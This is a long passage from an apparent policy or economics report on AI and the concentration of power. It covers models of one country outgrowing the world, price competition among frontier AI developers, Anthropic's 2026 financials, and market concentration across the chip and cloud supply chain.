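| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The right-hand column covers only about 80 runs, but the contrast is clear. When a lead grows through investment, a strong policy usually stops it. The follower also has more time. The median run without self-reinforcing technology takes 14.5 years to reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about ten years for runs with it, the fastest of which take three.

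Self-reinforcing technology resists these policies partly because of how the test is set up. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so if λx starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and technology still reinforces itself. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would presumably work much better, but it is hard to see how a follower could do that to a much richer rival.

Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it starts early, twice as many as if it starts at a fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcing technology, however, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points. At a fivefold gap, strong denial succeeds three times as often as weak denial, so force seems to matter at least as much as timing there.

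A bigger problem is that the follower may be unable to carry out these policies. Denial resembles the American chip controls on China, but the United States is the leader in that case and controls much of the supply. In the model, a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income has to restrict the leader's hardware. It could do this only if it or a willing partner made something the leader could not quickly replace.

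Containment needs the cooperation of third countries, which a two-bloc model leaves out. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) adds a group of "connector" countries, which are politically closer to each bloc than the blocs are to each other. These countries profit by carrying AI-related investment between the blocs. When the connector is modeled on Mexico, the obstacles to investment are about 40% lower than on the direct route between the rivals. The profit gives connectors a reason to keep dealing with both sides, so containment would probably be harder than in Sytsma's version. They would also give a follower another way to get what the leader refuses to sell it.

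### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson examines the same possibility with a simpler model in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output just by growing, without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

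If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio stays the same. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could then use its output to make more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots. That labour would produce more output, which could be used to make still more labour, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

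If each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output, the bigger economy grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, acting together, has 40%. By the time the country has grown tenfold, the others have grown only two and a half times, and its share is 86%. When it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. The others' output has almost tripled by then, so they are much richer than before, even though their share has fallen to 2%.

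For this to happen, economic output would have to double at least every couple of years. Davidson thinks that doubling times of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the argument fails. He also discusses four objections that apply even if those economists are wrong.

### Trade and the 50% condition

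Countries that trade with one another grow together, so the relevant comparison is between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it, since they produce the other 75%. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. It can still trade after that, but it can refuse any deal that would let the others keep up.

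Davidson thinks the United States might pass 50% of world output because of its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. The American share is 25%, which cannot rise eightfold, so he presumably means that the ratio of American output to everyone else's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a share of 73%.

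The British precedent is weaker than it looks, because Britain started with a very small share of world output and never came close to producing half. A small economy can increase its share much more easily than a country can outproduce the rest of the world. A coalition would need to gain much less, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country is self-sufficient, however. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries and requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more chips.

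Davidson accepts that a country would lose a lot of output by breaking away, but thinks it might do so anyway. In his example, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, so if the United States had more than half of world output before, it still does afterwards. The United States could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate better terms. If economies were doubling every year or even every week, they would soon recover the lost output.

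The example depends on the damage being equal. If the United States starts with 60% of world output and its output falls to a third of its former level, while the rest of the world's falls only to half, each side ends up with 20% of the original total and the United States loses its majority. The country that breaks off trade has to replace what everyone else made, while the others have to replace only what it made and can still buy from one another. It will therefore probably lose more, unless AI was what the others most needed.

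### Diffusion

Davidson considers the spread of technology between countries the strongest objection, because copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the 20th century. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers currently cannot stop well-resourced states from stealing their models, so a skilled follower may always be able to catch up by theft.

Davidson's most interesting reason for expecting diffusion is that most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. AI can supply an enormous amount of thinking, but turning ideas into products also takes all three, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services where those things are. For example, workers in existing German factories might build robots with instructions from an American AI. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in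 Germany, so much of the world's new industry would grow outside the leading country.

Who profits from this depends on competition between AI companies. A single American company could charge German manufacturers monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains instead. A supplier such as ASML could also wait a few months and deal with the second-best AI company. Close competition between companies within a country would therefore help keep power divided between countries.

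For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would have to stop many of these sales. The country would then be poorer in the short run and would lose customers to Chinese competitors. Excluding friendly democracies would also conflict with many Americans' values. Davidson thinks stopping the sales would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and sees two ways it might happen. A small group that had seized power in the United States could use obedient AI to run the government and block exports. Or the United States and its allies could extend the existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

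The second seems far more likely, since the controls already exist and the allies together produce more than half of world output. But if the allies remained independent of one another, the world would not be strictly unipolar, because several states would share power within the bloc. Together, they could still dictate to everyone outside it.

### The danger of setting a precedent

Davidson's last objection is that the members of such a coalition might not trust each other. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing obvious stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer that no bloc forms.

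He thinks this may not hold a coalition back. Its members might simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that they do not expect any smaller group to share in the same way, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away.

For a real American-led bloc, the worry seems more serious than these replies suggest. If the bloc had 55% of world output and the United States alone had 30%, the United States would produce more than half of the bloc's output. Its allies would be helping to create conditions in which it could leave them behind too. Common values might reassure them for a while, but governments change. Smaller members would have good reason to insist on keeping key technologies at home, as the Netherlands now does with ASML's machines.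 That would preserve some of the diffusion that the bloc was meant to stop.

### Resources in space

Even a huge economic lead might be temporary, because followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought describes how the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet.

Most of the resources that a leading country could take before others are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect all of the Sun's energy might increase its output about a billionfold, if it did not run out of raw materials first. Even if other countries copied the design of its solar collectors, they could not use the sunlight it was already collecting.

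Davidson leaves open whether expanding into space would turn a moderate lead into an overwhelming one. A country with 60% of world output might take only 60% of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. Other countries would also have strong reason to resist if they expected it to take everything. But if getting there first matters a great deal, a country with 60% of output might take more than 90% of the solar system's energy. Davidson is more confident that a country that had already reached 90% of world output in some other way could use space to keep its share.

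A country would need to build a large industry in space before its rivals caught up, but the leading countries' AI models are now only months apart. Either that lead would have to grow considerably first, or industry would have to expand faster than it ever has. Space is therefore a greater threat to divided power in the long run than in the next few years.

### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging competitors. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's high-quality intellectual work.

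The company would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor catches up. To overtake everyone else, its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson has estimated elsewhere that physical capital might double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world did not grow. In a later note, he writes that faster doubling is more plausible if the company has the much better AI that a rapid burst of automated research could produce.

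It is easier for a company than for a country to avoid sales that would help its rivals catch up. But the company would have to keep its own government from interfering while it built industry that could make weapons. Davidson concludes that a company pulling ahead in this way is plausible but unlikely. The calculation supports him, and the monopoly the plan requires looks distant while the lead among American companies changes every few weeks.

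### Where the two analyses agree

Sytsma and Davidson agree that gradual progress does not by itself keep economic power divided. In both accounts, a country could get far ahead of the others without any sudden breakthrough or attack if the forces that increase its lead are stronger than diffusion. A small gap between AI models makes copying easier, but it does not rule this out, because countries can also differ in how much AI they use, how much hardware they own and how much they produce.

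Sytsma and Davidson differ on how large the leader has to be. In Sytsma's model, any lead grows, however small, if the feedback loops are strong enough. For Davidson, a lead grows by itself only if the leader produces more than half of world output. They differ mainly because Sytsma leaves out trade, apart from movements of capital. Davidson's condition is probably more realistic as long as countries outside the leading bloc can trade with one another. It makes domination by one country considerably harder than Sytsma's simulations suggest.

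Neither analysis shows that an economic lead would let a country dictate to others. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage is not the same as the power to coerce, and Davidson sets aside whether rivals would use force to stop a country from pulling ahead. Davidson does argue that producing over 99% of world output would amount to a decisive strategic advantage. That is hard to dispute, but it is much less clear that a country three or five times as rich as its rival would have such an advantage.

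*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds to the doubt by arguing that a state that builds AGI must still turn it into wealth and influence. To do so, it has to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, which may sometimes prove unworkable. Population also matters, because Sytsma measures income per person and China has about four times as many people as the United States. If Americans became four times as rich as Chinese people on average, the two economies would be about the same size.

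In both accounts, much also depends on the leading country's choices about exports. When an American company sells AI to a foreign manufacturer, the sale reduces the deployment gap in Sytsma's model and spreads industry abroad in Davidson's.

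## How a market of several large developers works

A company remains an AI power only while it can pay for its next model. It has to earn that money from customers or raise it from investors, while selling a product that looks much like its competitors'. It might fail even if its current model is almost as good as the best, so a small gap in capability is not enough to keep power divided among companies.

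### High fixed costs and short product lives

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while running it costs a little more with each request. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) add a third cost, for adapting a model to particular customers, but they base their analysis mainly on the combination of expensive training and cheap use.

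Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run. If customers use 100 trillion tokens before the company replaces the model, the average cost is $12 per million. If they use ten times as many, the average cost falls to $3. The company with the most customers can therefore undercut the others and still make money.

A developer has to recover the cost of training a model quickly. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model an industry in which customers care how good an AI model is compared with its rivals, so a model loses value whenever a competitor releases a better one, even though it works as well as before. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. The median stay at the top of Epoch's index is about seven weeks, so a company has only a couple of months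 at a time in which it can charge extra for having the best model.

Each request to an AI model costs little to run, but the total is large. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Some of that presumably went into research and training. Even so, selling AI is quite unlike selling ordinary software, where another copy costs almost nothing.

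### When two models are nearly equal

If two companies sell identical models and both pay $2 to run a million tokens, neither can charge much more than $2 for long. If both charged $10, either could take all the customers by charging $9.90. The other would then cut its price to $9.80, and so on down to $2, where neither earns anything towards the cost of training. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

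Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, work out what happens when one model is somewhat better. In their example, everybody agrees which model that is, but people differ in how much they care. A buyer values a model of quality *q* at θ*q*, with θ spread evenly from 0 to 1, and running a model costs nothing. Call the leader's quality *H* and the follower's *L*. A buyer picks the leader's model if the extra quality is worth the extra price, that is, if

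θ > (leader's price − follower's price) / (H − L).

Among the others, those who value the follower's model at more than its price buy it, and the rest buy nothing. Each company sets the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. This leads to the following profits, before training costs:

leader's profit = 4H²(H − L) / (4H − L)²

follower's profit = HL(H − L) / (4H − L)²

When the leader's quality *H* is 1, raising the follower's quality *L* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the leader's profit from 0.163 to 0.022 and the follower's from 0.020 to 0.005. If there were 100 million buyers, and the keenest would pay up to $1,000 a year for the leader's model, the leader's annual profit would fall from about $16 billion to about $2 billion, and the follower's from about $2 billion to about $0.5 billion.

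| Follower's quality | Leader's yearly price | Follower's yearly price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follower | $500 | – | $25 billion | – |
| 0.5 | $286 | $71 | $16.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 0.8 | $125 | $50 | $7.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 0.95 | $33 | $16 | $2.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.99 | $7 | $3 | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion |

The follower earns only a quarter as much with a model of quality 0.95 as with one of quality 0.5, even though the better model is almost twice as good. The leader's and follower's profits both contain the factor *H* − *L*, the quality gap between their models, so both fall to zero as the gap closes. The follower earns the most when its model is four-sevenths as good as the leader's.

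If staying in the race costs each company $1 billion a year, both can afford it at 0.5. At 0.95, the follower loses half a billion dollars a year and eventually has to leave unless somebody else covers its losses. The leader then has the market to itself and earns $25 billion instead of $2.2 billion. Small gaps can therefore drive out the competitors that prevent a monopoly. This is a problem for the gradualist claim, which usually counts small gaps as a reason to expect many AI powers.

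A company that expected to remain second forever would do best to stay well behind. For example, if the leader's quality rose from 1 to 1.2 while the follower's stayed at 0.95, the follower's profit would almost quadruple. But real followers hope to overtake, and with a 5% gap the leader earns over four times as much as the follower. Each company therefore has reason to spend heavily on getting ahead, even though a close race leaves both poorer.

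Werner and her co-authors studied whether competitors would share their training. If both share everything, their models become equally good and their revenue falls to zero. If only the follower shares, both earn more, because the leader pulls ahead. Distillation does the opposite by improving only the follower's model, which gives leaders a commercial reason to fight it, whatever they think about national security.

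As the follower improves from 0.5 to 0.95, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay rises from about $27 billion to $47 billion, while the companies' combined profit falls from $18 billion to under $3 billion. A government that hoped to tax AI profits and share them out would then have less to tax. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, makes the same point about opening up concentrated AI markets.

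The example measures quality by what people would pay, so its 5% gap doesn't correspond to a 5% gap on Arena or any other index. A bank might pay far more for a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes. The example also relies on three assumptions that aren't quite true of AI: that each company can serve every customer who wants its model, that all buyers rank the two models the same way, and that nobody minds switching.

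### What keeps prices above running cost

A company gains nothing by cutting prices if it has no computing capacity left to serve new customers. Suppose 100 buyers would each pay up to $10, serving each buyer costs $1, and two companies with identical models each have enough chips to serve 50 buyers. Both can charge $10. If each builds enough capacity to serve all 100, the price falls towards $1.

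AI companies may stay short of computing capacity for some time. Zhang and Zhang argue that cheaper AI increases total demand for computing because customers start using AI more intensively. For example, a firm that once asked a model one question might now run an agent that calls the model hundreds of times, checks its own work and starts again. Developers' total revenue could then grow even as their prices fall.

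But developers are also building very fast. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion on buying and leasing, almost entirely to secure computing capacity (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). If its competitors do the same and demand disappoints, the shortage that protects prices will end just when every developer has enormous bills to pay.

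AI companies can also avoid a price war by being good at different things. If programmers would pay $20 more for one model and lawyers $20 more for another, each company can charge its own group up to $20 above running cost before the other can profitably win those customers. AI companies already specialise to some extent. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, and 80% of Anthropic's business comes from companies, according to PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors.

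In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue for far more specialist models. They propose software "routers" that send each question to whichever of thousands of models is best suited to it, so that a small developer could make a living from one speciality. Several of them work at Martian, which builds routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They admit that most users prefer a single product that does everything, which makes it hard for specialists to find customers. Routers would help specialists, but would probably make competition between general models harsher, because a router can switch to a cheaper model for every question. For now, most customers stay with a supplier out of habit, and many have built their systems around one, which helps keep prices above cost.

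Finally, investors can keep a company alive when revenue from its customers wouldn't. In November, Anthropic's first public share sale raised $81.3 billion, and six companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. In the spring, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives as a reason Anthropic's lead might not last. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

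Some of this money returns to investors as revenue. Grogan describes how Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which spent heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services. By February 2026, Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using its own assumptions. Grogan expected this arrangement to collapse, but it hasn't so far, and the public has since bought Anthropic shares at a price that makes Amazon's stake worth over $100 billion. Still, suppliers provided a good part of the new money, and they might all want to stop investing at once if demand for chips fell.

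### How many companies a growing market can hold

A bigger market doesn't always have room for more developers. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that it depends on whether companies can win customers by spending more on quality in advance.

In a standard model, every company pays the same fixed cost *F* to enter the market. If *N* equal companies share total sales of *S*, each earns S/N² before that cost, so the market can support up to √(S/F) of them. With sales of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $4 billion, it can support five companies. If sales quadruple and the fixed cost stays the same, it can support ten.

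If they can, each company spends more as the market grows, because every percentage point of market share is worth more. The fixed cost rises along with sales and leaves no room for newcomers. Let doubling quality multiply the fixed cost by 2^β. In a large market, the number of companies then settles where

N + 1/N = 2 + β/2.

The size of the market has dropped out.

| Cost of doubling quality | Companies the market can hold |
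|---|---|
| 16 times as much (β = 4) | 3 |
| 64 times as much (β = 6) | 4 |
| About 1,000 times as much (β = 10) | 6 |

The cheaper it is to improve quality, the fewer companies survive, since each has more to gain by outspending the others.

AI looks much more like this second kind of market. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the three companies with the most capable models. By 2025, Anthropic's yearly revenue had grown from $41 million to $4.6 billion. But the leading American group had grown only to about five companies, with the addition of xAI and Meta, while the cost of a frontier training run kept rising.

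These limits are illustrations, because nobody knows β for AI. Doubling what customers will pay for a model is different from doubling its benchmark score. The companies Sutton describes also pay for their own quality, whereas AI followers get much of theirs cheaply from the leaders, which should leave room for more companies. And a company whose government or parent company covers its losses can survive even if the market can't support it.

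Earlier work by Sutton and Avner Shaked gives a harsher limit for markets where every buyer cares about quality at least half as much as the keenest one. In the two-company example, this means θ runs from 0.5 to 1. If the follower's quality is 0.8 and it gives its model away, the leader can charge $100 a year and still keep every customer. Free models therefore survive because many people don't need the best one. In work where mistakes are expensive for everybody, such as designing chips, the second-best model might sell very little at any price.

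### Natural monopoly or commodity?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. Water supply is the usual example. If five developers each spend $10 billion to train nearly equal models, their customers and investors pay $50 billion for what one company could have done for $10 billion.

Vipra and Korinek think that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Fixed costs are high, and one company can use the same staff, data and chips to make models for many purposes more cheaply than separate companies could. The first company in the market gains an advantage, although it has to keep investing to keep it. Chips, data and skilled researchers are also scarce. Vipra and Korinek expect one or a few leading developers, and fierce competition among the models behind the frontier.

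Vipra and Korinek were arguing in part against a leaked memo from May 2023, in which a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from competitors. Since then, only a few companies have operated at the frontier, as Vipra and Korinek expected, and competition behind it has been fierce. But no monopoly has appeared. Although a single supplier would be cheaper, a monopoly emerges only if one company gets ahead and stays there long enough for the others to give up, and so far the lead has changed hands too often for that.

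A loop like Sytsma's development flywheel could also give one company a lasting lead, because its customers' use produces data for improving the model. For example, a 1% lead in quality might bring 10% more use. The lead halves with each cycle if the extra data improves the model by 0.5%, and doubles if it improves the model by 2%. Zhang and Zhang show that a market of equal companies becomes unstable once they learn from such data fast enough relative to how quickly old data loses its value. One company then takes the whole market, even without unfair pricing or barriers to entry.

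The support for this comes from theory and simulations, so it remains open which side of the threshold real companies are on. OpenAI's history suggests that the effect of feedback has been weak. It was the clear market leader in mid-2023 and presumably had the most feedback to learn from, but competitors have repeatedly overtaken it. A loop in which better models do more of the research might be stronger. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to "close the loop" in this way, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

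Grogan takes the opposite view, that models have become a commodity like wheat or steel. Grogan argues that open-weight models are good enough for most purposes, that running costs are heading towards zero, and that the profits will go to companies that build applications on other companies' models. When Grogan wrote this in March 2026, Anthropic was finishing a quarter with about $4.7 billion in revenue. Two quarters later, its quarterly revenue was $16.96 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers can get the same product elsewhere for almost nothing.

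Grogan is right about older models. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's survey, the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Part of that drop came from lower running costs and the rest from competition. Developers can charge very little for what all of them could do two years ago, though they can still charge well for what only a few of them can do. This is close to what Vipra and Korinek predicted for models at and behind the frontier.

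High profits don't prove that AI models aren't a commodity, because a commodity can be very profitable while it is scarce, as oil is in some years. If developers' margins come only from a shortage of computing capacity, they should disappear when capacity catches up with demand, but a good part of them should remain if customers are paying for better or more specialised models.

### Revenue and margins in late 2026

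Until October 2026, outsiders mostly judged these companies by their *run rate*, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic then published a prospectus for its share sale, and an updated version in November added third-quarter figures.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion | about 1,300% |
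| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 772% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 176% |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 4% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 3% |

The much larger loss in the headlines, such as the $80.7 billion for half a year in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), is a poor measure of how the business is doing. About $72 billion of it involved no cash payment and arose because Anthropic's higher valuation made the notes that investors can convert into shares more valuable.

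The accounts also show how misleading run rates can be. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives a run rate of $9 billion for the end of 2025, about twice that year's revenue. The $47 billion it gives for late May 2026 matched the pace of revenue, which was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, or $46 billion a year, but was far from the amount already earned.

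OpenAI has also filed to go public but is only considering a listing next year, TheWrap reports in *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Outsiders know about its revenue only from run rates in the press. Futurum Group warns that Anthropic counts revenue gross, while its peers count it net. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, one developer might record $100 and another $80 for the same sale. Ranking the two companies by revenue is therefore unreliable unless one figure is clearly larger.

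Anthropic's quarterly figures are the best available test of what happens to a developer that falls behind. Its revenue grew by about 140% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to others. He writes that customers disliked several of its releases and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Demand may also be weaker in the summer. In the two-company example, a company that falls from first place to a close second loses about three-quarters of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue still rose by over $5 billion. Customers care about relative quality, but the market was growing fast enough that a company in second place could still grow substantially.

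Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook estimated that Anthropic keeps about 44% of its revenue after paying the cost of serving customers. In the standard model from two sections ago, each of N equal companies keeps 1/N of its revenue, so 44% would fit a market with two or three competitors. Anthropic's market has more than that, and scarce capacity and specialisation probably explain some of the difference.

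Investors expect such margins to last. PitchBook calculated that investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May were assuming margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times the present rate. The November share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees.

### Customers and concentration

Anthropic reports that more than half of the *Fortune* 500 each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, as did over 30% of the 2,000 companies on a similar global list. These figures show how widely its models have spread, but not its share of the market, since the same companies may also be paying OpenAI and Google.

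Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. One company with the whole market scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, which is spread over a dozen providers. That is as concentrated as a market of about nine equal companies, and well below the 1,800 at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated. Frontier model use is also the least concentrated part of the AI industry that he measured.

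How concentrated the market looks depends on what one counts. By number of models, there is hardly any concentration, since thousands are available to download. By revenue, concentration is probably higher than Akimitsu's figure for use, because the best models cost more. In the two-company example, the leader always has twice as many customers as the follower, which gives an HHI of about 5,600. With a 5% quality gap, the leader also charges about twice as much, so the HHI by revenue is about 6,900. Far fewer than a dozen companies have models good enough for the hardest programming work, so a count limited to those models would also show a more concentrated market.

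Akimitsu himself cites several economists who warn against inferring market power from such an index, and the example shows why they are right. As the follower's quality rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the HHI by revenue falls only from about 8,000 to 6,900, but the leader's price falls by almost 90%, so two companies can compete fiercely even when the index is high. An HHI of 1,150 also doesn't show whether the dozen providers can pay for their next models.

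### What an ordinary AI oligopoly might look like

If no developer gets far ahead, the most likely outcome is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, as in aircraft or memory chips. Perhaps three to six companies would train frontier models. Each might have 30% to 50% of its revenue left after running costs and spend nearly all of that on the next model. Operating profits would then be close to zero in years of heavy investment, as Anthropic's were in 2026.

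Each company would sell an expensive model for the hardest work, a cheaper one for everyday use, and a very cheap one that competes with open-weight models. The expensive model would earn most of the profit. Customers would know one company for programming and another for the assistant that comes with their phone or office software. A dozen or so other developers would sell models several months behind the leaders' for much less, or give them away. These models wouldn't threaten the leaders' best products, but they would stop the leaders from charging much for last year's.

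Few newcomers would reach the frontier, and most that did would already be rich. Meta fell far behind but returned to the frontier in 2026, using money from its advertising business. A start-up could more easily enter the market by specialising or by improving an open-weight model.

A company can stop being an AI power without going bankrupt. It might skip a generation of training because the next one costs too much, and then earn its income from older models or from applications that run on a competitor's. Its customers would barely notice. Several companies would probably drop out around the same time, since the leading developers all depend on investors' confidence in AI. In October 2026, AI shares fell worldwide over doubts that spending on data centres would pay off quickly enough, though Anthropic still raised money a few weeks later. A longer fall would do the most harm to companies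 without other income, whatever the quality of their models, and would favour those like Google and Meta that can pay for training with advertising revenue.

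## Who controls the chips, cloud services and customers

The developers in such an oligopoly would compete for customers but buy most of what they need from the same few suppliers. A company or state that controls a step in the supply chain they all depend on could decide which of them stay in business, even if their models are equally good. Power over AI may therefore be less divided than the number of developers suggests.

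### From chip-making machines to applications

Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to measure market concentration in the AI supply chain. The American threshold for high concentration is 1,800. For two steps in the chain, he gives only the largest share, so the HHI shown here is a minimum, calculated by squaring that share.

| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 |
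| Software for designing chips | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Making the most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% | at least 8,464 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor | Largest of three companies, 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC of Taiwan, 90% | 8,100 |
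| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,396 |
| Cloud services | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | Largest developer, 19% | about 1,150 |

ASML and TSMC have little reason to favor one AI developer, because they earn more when several customers compete for their products. The same is mostly true of Nvidia, although it owns shares in Anthropic. Governments are more likely to use these bottlenecks against a rival, as the United States does with its chip controls.

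A state that controls a bottleneck can do more damage by stopping supply than by raising the price. If a material makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise adds 0.9% to that cost, but without the material nobody can make the chip. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. This leverage can weaken over time because gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Existing ore and zinc processing plants could yield about five times today's production if they installed equipment to recover the gallium, which takes years.

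No country controls the whole chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines, Taiwan has the most advanced factories, the United States has the leading chip designer, and China refines the minerals. This concentration makes AI developers less independent, but it also gives several states a way to hurt the others, which helps keep power divided among states.

The cloud market looks only moderately concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding 63% of it. But Google also sells its own frontier models, and all three companies own shares in AI developers that rent computing power from them. The 63% is only a rough guide to who controls the computing power for AI, because it measures revenue from cloud services of every kind, including hosting for ordinary websites.

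The low figure for models depends on whose use is measured. Akimitsu takes it from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Its customers can switch models easily, and in July 2026 about 66% of their use went to Chinese models. Large companies often buy directly from a developer. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) gives Anthropic 32% of companies' use of models through paid interfaces, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 2,049, above the American threshold.

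Akimitsu concludes that markets are more concentrated closer to the raw materials, but he does not measure the products through which AI reaches its users. By Besanson's figures, Google has about 90% of the world's web searches, 72.5% of phone operating systems and 68% of browsers. The search market alone would have a concentration score of at least 8,100. Anthropic's Claude Code has 54% of the market for AI programming tools, so that market would score at least 2,916. The market for models seems unusually competitive, since its suppliers are concentrated and, in some markets, so is access to customers.

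### Many developers in two countries

Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, of only about 490 for the organisations that release frontier models in 2025, equivalent to 20 developers of equal size. The HHI for the developers' home countries is much higher, rising from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

Both can be true because the country figure adds up the shares of all developers in a country before squaring them. Suppose ten companies each have 10% of a market, with five companies in each of two countries. The HHI by company is 10 × 10² = 1,000, but by country it is 2 × 50² = 5,000.

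The figure for 2026 is weak, because it covers only 23 models released up to July. It matches a split in which one country released 16 of them, another six and a third one:

10,000 × (16² + 6² + 1²) / 23² = 5,539.

If three of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the HHI would be 4,745. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an HHI of about 4,100. The evidence for the rise from 2,977 to about 4,100 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the rise since.

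The HHI by country can be high even when no country dominates. Two countries that each had half of the releases would give a score of 5,000. A higher score does require one country to have more than half of the releases, but a minor model counts as much as the best one in the world.

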